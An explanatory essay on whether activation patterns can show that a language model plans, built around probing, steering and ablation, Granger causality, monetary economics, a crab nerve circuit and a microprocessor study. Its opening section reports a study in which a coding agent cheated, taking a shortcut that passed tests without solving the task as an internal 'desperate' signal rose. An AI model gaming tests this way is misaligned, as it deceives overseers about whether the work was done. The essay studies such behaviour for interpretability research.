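# Can Temporal Patterns in a Model's Activations Show That It Is Planning?

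## Prediction, intervention and the claim that a model plans

A language-model agent is a program that works through a task by calling a language model repeatedly. At each agent step, the model reads what has happened so far, writes its reasoning and an action, and receives the result of that action. Researchers can record the numbers the model computes internally, called activations, and track how they change from step to step.

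Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) contains one such chart. An agent had to write a function that would pass a set of tests, but no honest solution could run within the time limit. An internal signal the researchers labelled "desperate" was low during the first attempt and rose after each failure. It spiked when the agent considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the problem, and the agent then took that shortcut.

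Anyone watching the signal could have predicted the cheating, but the rise alone doesn't show that the signal caused it. The signal may have led the agent to take the shortcut, or it may only have tracked the failures while something else in the model responded to them by cheating. Someone who read only the transcript, with its repeated failures, might have predicted the shortcut just as well. Even if the signal did contribute to the cheating, that would not make it a plan. A plan contains information about what the agent is going to do, and a measure of mounting pressure may contain none. These distinctions hardly matter for an early-warning system, which only needs to predict, but they matter a great deal for the claim that the model was planning to cheat, or that it meant to.

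### What researchers can record and change

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes text one token at a time. It processes tokens through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token position. These numbers are called activations. An activation trajectory is a sequence of activations, or of a quantity computed from them, ordered by token position or agent step. One agent step can run to hundreds of tokens, so a researcher making a chart like the "desperate" one must first choose which positions to include.

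A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from a model's activations. The researcher collects activations from many runs, labels each with what happened later, fits the probe on part of the data and tests it on the rest. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues did this in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* with an agent that clicks and types its way through live websites. In 32.6% of its 2,071 actions, the agent named a button or text field that was not on the page. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any tokens, predicted these errors with an AUC of 0.80. Given one action with this error and one without, the probe would score the one with the error as riskier about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

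Probing doesn't change the model, whereas an intervention changes something from outside so that the researcher can observe the effects downstream. Steering is an intervention that adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. Aghzal and colleagues steered with a direction that a probe had learned, at the point where the agent starts to name the page element. Errors fell by up to 85%, but 7% of the valid actions turned into errors. This is good evidence that the direction matters at that point, but not quite evidence that it matters at the end of the prompt, where the early prediction came from. Both the prediction and the steering got much worse when the researchers only reformatted the list of available actions.

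Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another run. If two prompts differ in a single word, and copying an activation from the first run into the second makes the second output resemble the first, that activation carries something the output depends on. The method needs two runs that match almost everywhere, and runs by agents rarely do. Aghzal and colleagues tried to build matching pairs by deleting the agent's chosen action from its list of options. Only 38% of these deletions produced the error they needed, and after one more step the two runs had usually reached pages too different to compare.

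Ablation removes a component or direction inside the model, or sets it to zero. If a behaviour then disappears, it may have depended on the removed part, or the ablation may have damaged the model more generally. Any crude intervention carries this risk. When Aghzal and colleagues multiplied the output of part of one layer by ten, the web agent made errors, but it wrote strings like "VAR-1000000000", which are unlike the plausible "Search" boxes it invents without the intervention.

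### Two forecasts

Economists have long had series that they could record but not easily manipulate. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, proposed a test for such data that needs no intervention at all. Make two forecasts of a series Y. One uses Y's own past, along with any other series to hand. The other uses all of that and the past of X as well. If adding X makes the forecast better, X Granger-causes Y. The usual measure is

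$$F_{X \to Y} = \ln\left(\frac{\text{variance of the error without } X}{\text{variance of the error with } X}\right)$$

If adding X to the forecast reduces the error variance from 4 to 3, F = ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If X doesn't improve the forecast, the ratio is 1 and F is 0. A related measure, transfer entropy, measures the reduction in uncertainty instead of forecast error. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009) proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that F is exactly twice the transfer entropy for normally distributed data.

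Adding a series can never increase the error on the data used to fit the forecasts, so even a useless X tends to score slightly above zero. One remedy is to test the forecasts on new data. In their memoir *Clive Granger*, fellow econometricians Hendry and Teräsvirta (2013) report that Granger had meant the test to be done this way and was disappointed that people mostly ran it on the data they had already fitted.

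A deeper problem remains with unlimited data and perfect forecasts. Granger wrote that his definition was "based entirely on the predictability of some series", and he warned that a missing third series could produce spurious causality. One of his own examples, slightly trimmed, shows how. Let H be a series that nobody has recorded, and let

$$X_t = H_t + \text{noise}, \qquad Y_t = H_{t-1} + \text{noise}$$

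so that H shows up in X at once and in Y one step later. Give H and both noise terms a variance of 2, and let every value be independent of the ones before it. Y's own past is then no help in forecasting Y, and the error variance is 2 + 2 = 4. The last value of X, however, is a blurred view of the very H that is about to appear in Y. It cuts the uncertainty about that H from 2 to 1, and so the error variance falls to 3. F is 0.29 again. Yet if someone reached in and set X to another value, Y would not move at all. H is a hidden common cause, and once a researcher adds it to the data, X has nothing left to contribute.

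Defenders of Granger causality mostly accept this. Critics wanted F to track the strength of the underlying mechanism, and Barrett and Barnett (2013) replied in *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism* that F is meant to measure only the reduction in prediction error. Barnett and colleagues state that only perturbing a system can unambiguously identify its physical causes.

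The test is also very easy to pass with language models. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) points out that any prompt with some bearing on the next token satisfies Granger's definition at every step of generation. A prompt can do this without containing a plan, so passing the test is not enough to show planning.

Researchers nevertheless use causal language for lagged relations between activations. In *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied features, which are directions in a model's activations that tend to respond to one concept each. They fitted a linear model in which the features at one token depend on the features at up to 20 earlier tokens, and they called the lagged links "time-delayed causal relations". In an American court opinion, for example, they reported a lagged link from a feature for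 "appeals" to a feature for "affirmed". The method provably recovers the true links if certain assumptions hold, including that the leftover noise in different features is independent. But the language model was reading text that people had written. Judges write "appeals" before "affirmed", so the two features would become active in that order even if neither influenced the other. One way to test for influence would be to ablate the "appeals" feature and check whether the "affirmed" feature weakens.

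### Predicting, changing, and what would have happened

Three questions are easy to confuse here: whether A predicts B, whether changing A changes B, and whether B would have differed in this particular run had A differed. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of modern causal inference, treats them as the rungs of a ladder, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) summarizes the rungs as seeing, doing and imagining.

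People who have just taken aspirin are more likely than others to have a headache, so seeing someone take a tablet should raise our estimate of the probability that they have one, P(headache | aspirin). Giving people aspirin, however, lowers the probability of a headache, written P(headache | do(aspirin)), where "do" marks an intervention. An average over many patients does not show whether a particular person whose headache went away after taking aspirin would have recovered without it.

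*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to language models and argues that evidence from one rung does not support claims on the next one up. Its running example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can read from some layer whether the model will refuse, this shows only that refusal is decodable at that layer. If replacing the layer's activation changes how often the model refuses, the layer influences refusal on the prompts tested. This does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention would work against new jailbreaks. The claim that a certain change would have made the model refuse a particular harmful prompt it had answered is about a run that never took place, and Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled data.

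Similarly, a rise in the coding agent's signal can predict cheating, and steering can show that increasing the signal increases cheating across many runs. Neither result shows whether the agent would have cheated in the recorded run if the signal had been held low.

### From a readable signal to an intention

Planning, in what follows, means forming a representation of a later outcome that then shapes the steps leading to it. Intent means acting in order to bring about an outcome, so that the action would change if it no longer led there. Both definitions turn on what would happen if something were different, which is why no amount of prediction can meet them alone. Between a readable signal and an intention there are four claims, each stronger than the one before:

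1. Information about a later step is present in the activations.
2. The model uses that information.
3. The model uses it as a plan.
4. The model intends the outcome.

A probe can support the claim that information is present in a model's activations, but that does not show that the model is planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the model has no plan. Information can also be present in the activations without any later computation using it.

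To show that a model uses the information a probe decodes, a researcher has to intervene on the activations. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), which studies poems, has separate terms for information that can be decoded and information that the model uses. A position holds a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can decode the coming rhyme word there much better than elsewhere. It counts as a "causally active planning site" only if patching in the activation from a run with a different rhyme redirects the output towards that rhyme. The second term is arguably too strong, because redirecting the rhyme shows that the model uses the information, but a plan would also have to affect the words leading up to the rhyme.

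Hanna and Ameisen make this extra condition explicit and call it backward planning. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and ablating that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. The model would then be using the representation, but it would have written "is" anyway, so the representation did not affect the words in between. In contrast, "Someone who handles financial records is" calls for "an accountant", so the model must choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches the noun. When Hanna and Ameisen ablated the features for the coming noun in Qwen-3 models, a family of open language models, the probability of a correct "an" fell, while that of a correct "a", the more common article, hardly changed.

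The features for "accountant" might promote "an" only because the model associates the two words, without reasoning back from the noun to the article. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun features while freezing all the others, which left only the direct route to the output. The effects were much weaker, so most of the influence ran through intermediate features, such as those that promote "a" or "an". This is planning only one word ahead, but it meets the definition.

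Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, asked a small model to write code that sorts a list of pairs by their second element. The correct code ends by sorting on item 1, because programmers count from zero. A feature for that "1" was already active eight tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never wrote the "1", and produced code that failed its test. They contrast this with improvisation, where a feature for a word has an effect only just before the model writes that word. They label a case "can't say" if the word was already in the prompt or if the intervention made the output nonsensical. Other studies could use this category too, since ablation and steering can easily break a model.

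Testing for intent requires a different experiment, one that changes something outside the activations. Suppose the coding agent learns that its shortcut will no longer pass the tests. An agent that took the shortcut in order to pass should now drop it or look for another. An agent that writes the same shortcut regardless has something closer to a habit, no matter how early a probe could read the shortcut from its activations. Philosophers and legal theorists require more than this for intent, but steering alone can't provide even this minimal test, because it changes the signal without changing whether the shortcut passes the tests.

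## Money and national income: when the effect comes before the cause

Economists had good reason to want a causal test that needs no intervention, since they can't double a country's money supply as an experiment. In the 1960s they were arguing about the money supply's role in the economy. The monetarists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz had found in almost a century of American records that changes in the money stock, roughly cash plus bank deposits, tended to come before changes in national income. According to Christopher Sims's Nobel lecture, *Statistical Modeling of Monetary Policy and Its Effects* (2011), they concluded that erratic monetary policy was the main cause of booms and recessions. Keynesians such as James Tobin agreed that money and income moved together, but doubted that the timing showed which one drove the other.

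### Tobin's economy, where money does nothing

Tobin (1969), in *Money and Income*, described an imaginary economy in which money has no effect on income and still moves first. Cagan (1989), in *Money-Income Causality*, explains how it works:

1. Banks supply whatever amount of money people want to hold, so the money stock only follows demand.
2. People want to hold more money when they buy more, and also when they own more financial wealth, such as bonds.
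3. In a boom, rising incomes bring in more tax. The government's deficit shrinks, so it issues fewer new bonds. Tobin assumes that companies, which are borrowing to invest, don't issue enough extra bonds to make up the difference.
4. The demand for money that comes from wealth therefore weakens, and this outweighs the demand that comes from extra purchases. Money turns down while income is still rising.

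In a slump, all of this happens in reverse. An observer would repeatedly see money fall before income and might well advise the central bank to keep money steady, but following that advice would achieve nothing.

Tobin compared this economy with a second one, built on Friedman's ideas, in which money drives everything. People in the second economy decide how much money to hold based on their long-run income. When the money supply grows, current income has to jump at once, because only a large jump changes people's view of their long-run income enough for them to hold the extra money. Money therefore leads income only briefly. The lead in the real data was long, which fitted the first economy, where money has no effect, better than the second. Tobin told a conference on controlling the money supply that timing "is no evidence about causation whatsoever".

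Friedman replied that Tobin had assumed a peculiar demand for money, and Cagan adds that for most of US history the deficit was too small to produce such a lead. These are fair objections to the model as a description of America, but they don't make the inference from timing valid, because one coherent counterexample shows that one variable can lead another without influencing it. Cagan grants that leads are not conclusive, but thinks they are still some evidence when economists have independent reasons to expect an effect.

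A simpler way to get a false lead is to compare the *growth* of money with the *level* of income. In a smooth four-year cycle, the growth rate of a series peaks a year before the series itself does, so money growth would lead income even if money and income rose and fell together.

### A stricter test, and what an interest rate did to it

Granger's test demands more than a lead, since the past of money must improve a forecast that already uses the past of income. In 1972 Sims applied an equivalent test to US data from after the Second World War. He explained income by past, current and *future* money:

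$$Y_t = \sum_{j=-m}^{n} b_j M_{t-j} + \text{error}$$

The terms with negative *j* are future values of money. If income influences money, an unexpected rise in income today will affect money later, so future money will help "explain" today's income. If there is no such feedback, the coefficients on future money should be zero. *Testing Causality in Economics* (Sarker, 1990) reports that Sims took logarithms of the data and then replaced each value $x_t$ with $x_t - 1.5x_{t-1} + 0.5625x_{t-2}$, to remove most of what it carried over from the two values before it.

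Future money added nothing. Money helped to predict income, but income did not help to predict money, as monetarists would have expected. Mises Wire's *Granger Causality* quotes Sims as writing that the method rests on "a sophisticated version of the post hoc ergo propter hoc principle", the principle that whatever follows an event was caused by it. Christiano (2012), in *Christopher A. Sims and Vector Autoregressions*, notes that Sims already knew the result could arise even if money were completely unimportant, but thought this unlikely.

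Sarker reports that Goodhart and Gowland found causation running in exactly the opposite direction in British data in 1976. Two years later, Mehra reversed the American regression, using income and interest rates to explain money. To Sims's surprise, this equation also passed the test, so each variable now appeared to cause the other. Sims concluded that the variables had to be modeled together in one system.

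Sims used a vector autoregression, a set of equations that forecast each series from its own past and the past of all the others. Whatever the equations fail to forecast counts as a "surprise", and the researcher can estimate how much of the later variation in output comes from surprises in money. In *Comparison of Interwar and Postwar Business Cycles* (1980), Sims first did this with monthly production, prices and money. Money surprises accounted for a substantial fraction of the variation in production, both between the wars and after 1945. He then added a short-term interest rate and found that, for the postwar period, the central role of money "evaporates".

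Cagan ran a similar comparison on quarterly data from 1951 to 1987, using two years of past values for each series. Money was a highly significant predictor of output until he added an interest rate, which weakened its significance level to .035. A result this strong would turn up about 3.5% of the time if money added nothing. This still passes the usual 5% threshold, but Cagan found that adding money barely changed the size of the forecast errors.

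Sims withdrew his support for the monetarist reading. He had also found that past interest rates predicted much of the movement in money, and that past production predicted a good part of the movement in interest rates. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that changes in the money supply are mostly erratic mistakes by the central bank. Litterman and Weiss's *Money, Real Interest Rates, and Output* later presented a model of the postwar data in which the money supply has no effect on output.

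But monetary policy may still affect national income even if money loses its predictive power once interest rates are added to the forecast. As McCallum pointed out in 1983, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, may carry out its policy by setting interest rates and letting the money stock adjust. The interest rate would then take predictive power away from money because it measures the policy more directly. In general, when a new variable makes an old one redundant, the forecasts look alike whether the new one is a hidden common cause, part of the route by which the old one works, or a better measure of the same thing.

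### Trends

Conclusions about money also depended on how researchers treated trends. Two unrelated series that each add a random step to their last value can drift together for decades, and a standard regression will then often show a strong relationship. Economists call this a spurious regression. Tests of Granger causality on trending data have a related weakness, because the usual critical values can be wrong for such series. Stock and Watson (1989), in *Interpreting the Evidence on Money-Income Causality*, cite simulations in which the test statistic was too large when the simulated data were built so that money had no predictive value.

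Stock and Watson show that a small modelling choice can change the result. In monthly US data from 1960 to 1985, they forecast the growth of industrial production from a year of past money growth, along with past production, prices and interest rates. The p-value for money was 0.141, which most researchers would report as no effect. When they added a straight-line time trend, the p-value fell to 0.038. Money growth had been drifting upwards, and removing the drift exposed shorter movements that did help to predict output. Stock and Watson conclude that money has predictive value, but they say that "causality" in their paper refers only to whether certain coefficients are zero.

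### Share prices and dividends

Some economists thought from the start that Sims's 1972 result had a different explanation. Fischer Black, best known for his work on option pricing, told Sims that money might predict income for the same reason share prices would.

Suppose a company normally pays a yearly dividend of $5 a share. If the interest rate is 5%, each share is worth 5/0.05 = $100. Each year, the company announces whether the next dividend will be higher or lower than usual, and these changes are unrelated from one year to the next. One year it announces $6. The extra dollar is a year away, so it is worth 1/1.05, or about $0.95, today. The share price rises to about $100.95 immediately, before the company pays the dividend.

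In this example, past dividends don't help predict the next dividend or the price, but the price predicts the next dividend exactly. The test therefore finds one-way Granger causality from price to dividend. But if a rich investor bought enough shares to push the price up to $110, the company would still pay $6. The price rose because an earlier announcement led buyers to expect the dividend. In this sense, the effect (the price rise) came before its cause (the dividend).

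Formally, the announcement is a hidden common cause, like the series H in the previous chapter's example. This case is especially general because a price set by people who look ahead will respond to any public news that bears on its future, so it will tend to predict whatever they care about. Sims wrote that the kind of test he had used would tend to show that any asset price from a well-functioning market "causes" any other publicly observable variable.

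Money can behave like this too, because people may hold more of it when they expect their income to rise, an argument Econlib attributes to Tobin and others. In 1989 Sims built a model in which the central bank raises interest rates when the money stock grows faster. In this model, money appears to cause income even though monetary policy has almost no effect on real output. Christiano reports that the model reproduced both Sims's one-way result of 1972 and its disappearance in 1980, but failed to match the data in other respects.

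Cagan was not persuaded. He argued that people forecast the economy badly, so their expectations could hardly explain strong correlations many months ahead. He added that if the central bank foresees a slump, it will often add money to prevent one, so money should rise before income falls. This kind of anticipation would hide a positive relation between money and income rather than create one.

### The thermostat

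Cagan's point about the central bank leads to the opposite error, in which a real cause has no visible relation to its effect. A heated room is the standard illustration. Suppose that every unit of fuel warms the room by 2°C above the temperature outdoors:

$$\text{room} = \text{outdoors} + 2 \times \text{fuel}$$

A perfect thermostat set to 20°C makes the boiler burn just enough fuel to keep the temperature there. The last column shows what would happen if someone jammed the boiler at 7 units.

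| Day | Outdoors (°C) | Fuel burned | Room (°C) | Room with fuel fixed at 7 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 14 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 18 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 24 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 20 | 20 |

Fuel use varies between 5 and 10 units over the four days, while the room stays at 20°C. Someone who saw only the fuel and room columns would conclude that the boiler doesn't heat the room. If they also saw the outdoor column, they would notice that fuel use is higher in colder weather, and might suspect that running the boiler makes it colder outside. Jamming the boiler shows that it does heat the room, because the room temperature then ranges from 14°C to 24°C.

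Real thermostats make small errors, so the room might vary between 19.8°C and 20.2°C. But if the thermostat already uses everything that could predict these errors, past fuel use can't predict them either, and fuel still does not Granger-cause temperature.

A central bank that perfectly offset every coming slump would leave the same kind of record, with money varying and income holding steady. *Granger-Causality and Stabilization Policy* constructs economies of this type, in which the rule for setting money changes how much output fluctuates although money never Granger-causes output. Christiano describes an earlier example by Thomas Sargent, in which money causes inflation, yet inflation Granger-causes money and not the reverse. This pattern results from how the central bank sets policy, and it changes when the policy does.

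Both errors are especially likely in a system that might be planning. A representation of a later outcome will predict that outcome, like the share price, whether or not it helps cause it. An agent that pursues a goal will work harder when it meets obstacles and ease off when it doesn't. If it usually succeeds, the activations that drive this effort may be uncorrelated with success, like the fuel. So a system may be planning even if its activations contain no predictive signal.

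### When the test does find a cause

Granger causality can still reveal a real effect under the right conditions. Halbert White and Xun Lu set these out in 2010, and Michael Eichler and Vanessa Didelez have related Granger's idea to Pearl's interventions in a similar way. Write the process that produces Y as

$$Y_t = q(\bar Y_{t-1},\ \bar X_{t-1},\ \bar Z_{t-1},\ U_t)$$

where a bar means the whole past of a series, Z stands for the other recorded variables, and U for everything that affects Y but that nobody recorded. The equation is structural, which means that it would go on holding if someone took control of X. The room equation is structural in this sense, since it held both with the thermostat working and with the boiler jammed. The main condition is

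$$\bar X_{t-1} \perp U_t \mid (\bar Y_{t-1},\ \bar Z_{t-1})$$

In words, once the recorded past of Y and Z is known, the past of X adds no information about U, the unrecorded influences on Y. If this holds and X still improves the forecast, the improvement can't come from U. It must come through q, so X has a direct effect on Y.

The share price violates the condition as long as Z omits the announcement, because the price contains information about it. Once Z includes the announcement, the condition holds and the price no longer improves the forecast.

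To conclude that X has *no* effect, a researcher also needs X to vary when Y's past and Z stay the same, and a forecasting model flexible enough to detect whatever effect there is. The thermostat example doesn't meet the first condition. Recording the outdoor temperature removes the hidden influence, but fuel use doesn't vary at a given temperature, since the boiler always burns 10 units when it is 0°C outside.

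No statistical test on the recorded data can fully confirm the main condition, because it concerns variables that were not recorded. The researcher has to defend it with knowledge of how the system works. For instance, an economist might know that the central bank receives last month's production figures only after it has made its decision.

### What economists used in place of experiments

Economists dealt with this problem by looking for changes in policy that were not responses to the economy. These changes come closest to an outside intervention, like someone jamming the boiler.

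Economists can occasionally compare crises in which the money stock behaved differently. In 1914 the United States had a banking panic, but a 1908 law let banks issue emergency notes. Cagan points out that the money stock did not fall much and no severe contraction followed, whereas in 1929–33 both money and output collapsed. This suggests that the loss of money caused some of the damage in the 1930s, although the two episodes differed in many other ways.

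Christina and David Romer searched for such episodes systematically in *Does Monetary Policy Matter?* (1989). They used the historical record to identify six occasions after World War II when the Federal Reserve in effect decided to cause a recession to bring down inflation. On average, unemployment then rose by about two percentage points. The method depends on reading the Federal Reserve's motives correctly. The Federal Reserve was also reacting to inflation, which could have affected unemployment by itself.

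Sims stayed with vector autoregressions but added a few assumptions about timing. In a 1986 model he assumed that the central bank could not react to output or prices within the same quarter, because the figures arrive late, and that interest rates affected private investment only after a delay. This let him separate unexpected policy changes from the central bank's usual responses. An unexpected tightening raised interest rates, reduced output and slowly lowered prices. According to a Nobel Prize press release, such studies typically find that growth weakens gradually and takes a couple of years to recover, while inflation usually takes one or two years to come down. Many later studies found the same pattern in other countries and periods. However, Sims acknowledged that he had chosen his assumptions partly to get "reasonable" responses, which makes the method somewhat circular.

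High-frequency studies use financial markets to measure policy surprises. Traders have already priced in the policy they expect, so a jump in interest-rate futures in the half hour around a Federal Reserve announcement reflects what they didn't expect. Anticipation, which caused so much trouble in the money-income tests, is useful here, but it can still cause problems. Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson reported in 2018 that professional forecasters became *more* optimistic about growth after a surprise rise in rates. They suggest that people take the rise as a sign that the central bank has seen good news. If so, the surprise mixes the effect of the policy with information about the future.

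On the whole, these methods suggest that monetary policy affects output but plays a much smaller role in causing business cycles than Friedman and Schwartz had claimed. Sims, in *The Role of Interest Rate Policy*, attributed only around 6% of business fluctuations to policy surprises. This figure excludes central banks' predictable responses to the economy, which make up most of what they do, so it doesn't measure how powerful monetary policy is. Similarly, if a thermostat rarely misfires, its mistakes will explain very little of the variation in a room's temperature, but the room will still get cold if someone turns off the heating.

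## Granger causality tested on known wiring: a crab's nerve circuit and a microprocessor

Economists argued about money for decades partly because nobody has a wiring diagram of an economy. Neuroscientists often use Granger causality to infer which cells or brain areas influence which, and they usually lack a wiring diagram too. But they know a few small nerve circuits well enough to check the method's results.

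Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder (2011) made this comparison on the pyloric circuit of a crab in *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*. The circuit drives a filter in the crab's gut that lets small food particles through and holds larger ones back for more chewing (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011, *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*).

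### A link with no synapse behind it

The core of the circuit has three groups of neurons. They fire in bursts, roughly once a second and always in this order:

- PD, the pacemaker, which consists of two PD neurons and a third cell, joined electrically so that they fire together
- LP, a single neuron
- PY, a group of five neurons

PD produces its rhythm by itself. All the chemical synapses in the circuit are inhibitory, so a burst in one group tends to silence another, and LP and PY fire when the inhibition wears off. PD and LP inhibit each other, as do LP and PY. PD also inhibits PY, but PY has no synapse onto PD. Biologists worked out this wiring in lobsters, whose core circuit is the same, by recording inside cells and deleting some of them, so the answer used to judge Granger causality came partly from interventions.

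Kispersky and colleagues recorded the circuit in four crabs and analyzed 3 to 10 seconds of activity from each. They converted the spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons fire, into smooth firing rates, and forecast each group's rate from the previous 400 milliseconds. The analysis found links from PD to LP, from LP to PY and from PY to PD. The first two are real, but no synapse runs from PY to PD, even though that link appeared in all four animals. The analysis also missed the three real connections that run against the firing order. Granger causality had recovered the order in which the neurons fire, which is visible in the recordings without it.

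PY can influence PD indirectly by inhibiting LP, which inhibits PD. Kispersky and colleagues thought 400 milliseconds was too short for this route to explain the link.

Kispersky and colleagues also tested whether Granger causality tracks the strength of a connection, using 84 simulated versions of the circuit in which they knew every synapse's strength. For each of the five real connections, synaptic strength accounted for at most 5% of the variation in F, the measure of how much one series improves the forecast of another. They suggest that this is because F reflects the total effect of one neuron on another, which depends on both the synapse and how excitable the receiving neuron is. A weak synapse onto an excitable neuron can have as much effect as a strong synapse onto a less excitable one.

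### Why a shared rhythm produces false links

Suppose that PD bursts at 0 milliseconds, PY at 700 and PD again at 1,000. At 950 milliseconds, someone who can see only the last 400 milliseconds of PD's activity sees silence. They would have seen the same silence at 750 milliseconds, so they can't tell how close the next burst is. If they can also see that PY started firing 250 milliseconds ago, they know that PD is due in another 50. Because PY improves the forecast, the test reports a link from PY to PD, even though making PY fire earlier would not make PD burst earlier.

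A longer window would not solve this problem, because it may remove the real link from PD to LP along with the false one from PY to PD. Once the window covers a whole cycle, PD's own past predicts when its next burst is due, so adding PY's past improves the prediction little. But LP's own past predicts LP's next burst just as well, so adding PD's past also improves that prediction little.

Two simulations support this explanation. In the first, Kispersky and colleagues wired three model neurons like the crab's circuit but made them fire irregularly. The false link disappeared (F was 0.001), and the method found four of the five real connections, narrowly missing the fifth. The second used the 84 simulated circuits, none of which had a synapse from PY to PD. F for this nonexistent connection averaged 0.22 in the 29 circuits with a normal rhythm and 0.15 in the 55 with abnormal firing patterns.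 Many brain rhythms are weaker and less regular than the crab's, so the problem may be milder there, but Kispersky and colleagues warn that it could still affect studies of brain waves.

### Recovering the wiring with better statistics

Two years later, a team including Kispersky and Marder did recover the circuit from recordings, in *Successful Reconstruction of a Physiological Circuit with Known Connectivity from Spiking Activity* (Gerhard, Kispersky and colleagues, 2013). They made two changes. First, they modelled spikes instead of smoothed rates, with each neuron's chance of firing at each moment depending on its own recent spikes and those of the other neurons. Second, they measured how much a spike in one neuron raises or lowers another's chance of firing, added up over the following 100 milliseconds, instead of how much it improves the forecast of the other's firing.

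All six possible connections were highly significant, so a significance test alone would again have indicated a synapse from PY to PD, which does not exist. However, this connection was the weakest of the six in all four recordings, and the simulated circuit kept its rhythm when the researchers removed it from the fitted model. Ranking it weakest in every recording required both the new model and the new measure. With the new model and Granger's measure, it was not the weakest in any recording. With the old model and the new measure, it was the weakest in only two.

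This may be partly because a strong influence doesn't always improve a forecast. If LP keeps PD silent when PD's own rhythm would have kept it silent anyway, the synapse has a real effect but adds little to the prediction.

Gerhard and colleagues also tested the model on recordings made before and after applying drugs. Picrotoxin, which blocks many of the circuit's synapses, weakened the estimated connections by 85% on average, as they had predicted. Caesium chloride made the estimated connections several times stronger, although it acts on a current within each neuron rather than on the synapses. This current normally helps a neuron recover from inhibition, so blocking it makes the same synapse more effective. The estimates therefore change in the right direction after an intervention, but they can't distinguish a change in the synapse from a change in the neuron that receives its signal.

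To draw the right diagram, the researchers also had to choose a cut-off for leaving out weak connections. They based it on prior knowledge of roughly how many connections to expect. Without that knowledge, they would have had a correct ranking of the connections but no good reason to delete only the weakest one.

In *Estimating Transfer Entropy in Continuous Time Between Neural Spike Trains*, Shorten, Spinney and Lizier (2021) avoided such a cut-off, though they used simulations of a similar circuit rather than recordings from crabs. They calculated transfer entropy, the close relative of Granger causality that measures reductions in uncertainty. Researchers usually do this by dividing time into bins and recording whether each contains a spike. Short bins make it impractical to look far back, while long bins blur the timing. Shorten and colleagues used the intervals between spikes instead,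 so they could keep precise timing and a longer history.

Shorten and colleagues also changed the test for whether a result could be due to chance. Researchers often shift one neuron's record in time and check whether the original scores higher than the shifted versions. But shifting also destroys any relation that comes from a shared rhythm or a common cause, so the original can score higher even when there is no direct influence. Shorten and colleagues instead swapped pieces of the first neuron's history between moments when the other recorded neurons had similar histories, which preserves the relation between the neurons that comes through the rest of the circuit.

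In nine simulated runs, the new method missed two real connections and classified every other possible connection correctly. The older method, with 50-millisecond bins, reported the false link from PY to PD in every run. It did so even with a corresponding version of the better chance test, so the bins were at least part of the problem.

Three assumptions justify reading these results as wiring:

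- The recordings include every neuron that matters (full observability).
- Once the direct causes of a neuron's activity are known, the past of a neuron that doesn't influence it adds nothing (the causal Markov condition).
- Every real influence leaves a statistical trace (faithfulness).

The first assumption is certain to hold in the simulation, and it nearly holds in the crab's circuit, because the three groups can sustain the rhythm in a dish. A researcher recording a few hundred neurons in a brain can't be sure that it holds. The perfect thermostat in the previous chapter violates the third assumption, because fuel heats the room but the room's temperature stays constant.

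The method also needs a lot of data. When Shorten and colleagues simulated a neuron with 18 background inputs, they detected fewer than half of the additional inhibitory connections they tested, even with 10,000 spikes.

### A microprocessor with every transistor on record

A crab's circuit is tiny, so success there may not carry over to larger systems. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and an early Atari games console. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and engineers know what every part of it does. The study treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours", but simulated only the start-up of each game.

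For the Granger analysis, Jonas and Kording averaged the switching of transistors within each of five regions of the chip, much as an electrode in the brain records the combined activity of many cells. Two regions were parts of the decoder, which turns instructions into control signals. The other three contained status bits, registers (which hold numbers), and the accumulator (the register where results of arithmetic go).

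The analysis correctly found that the decoder influences the status bits and that the registers influence the accumulator. But it also linked the two parts of the decoder during *Donkey Kong*, although they work independently, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during *Pitfall*. A clock signal drives the whole chip, so shared rhythms may have contributed to these errors, but Jonas and Kording did not test this.

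They also found transistors whose switching rate depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen. They show five examples, none of which is directly involved in setting that brightness. A probe might well decode brightness from such transistors, and a researcher could easily mistake them for part of the display circuit.

Jonas and Kording also removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start, but this did not settle what the transistors do. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, while removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game, which might mislead a neuroscientist into claiming to have found a "*Donkey Kong* transistor".

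These interventions were about as clean as interventions get, and they showed that *Donkey Kong* doesn't start without that transistor. The error is concluding that the transistor is specifically for *Donkey Kong*. Transistors form simple components such as adders, which many programs use in different combinations. One game may happen to need a certain component at start-up while the other two don't, and a fourth game might need it too. A transistor with no effect on start-up could also be essential a minute later. As in Joshi and colleagues' example of refusal, a part can affect a behaviour without being its mechanism.

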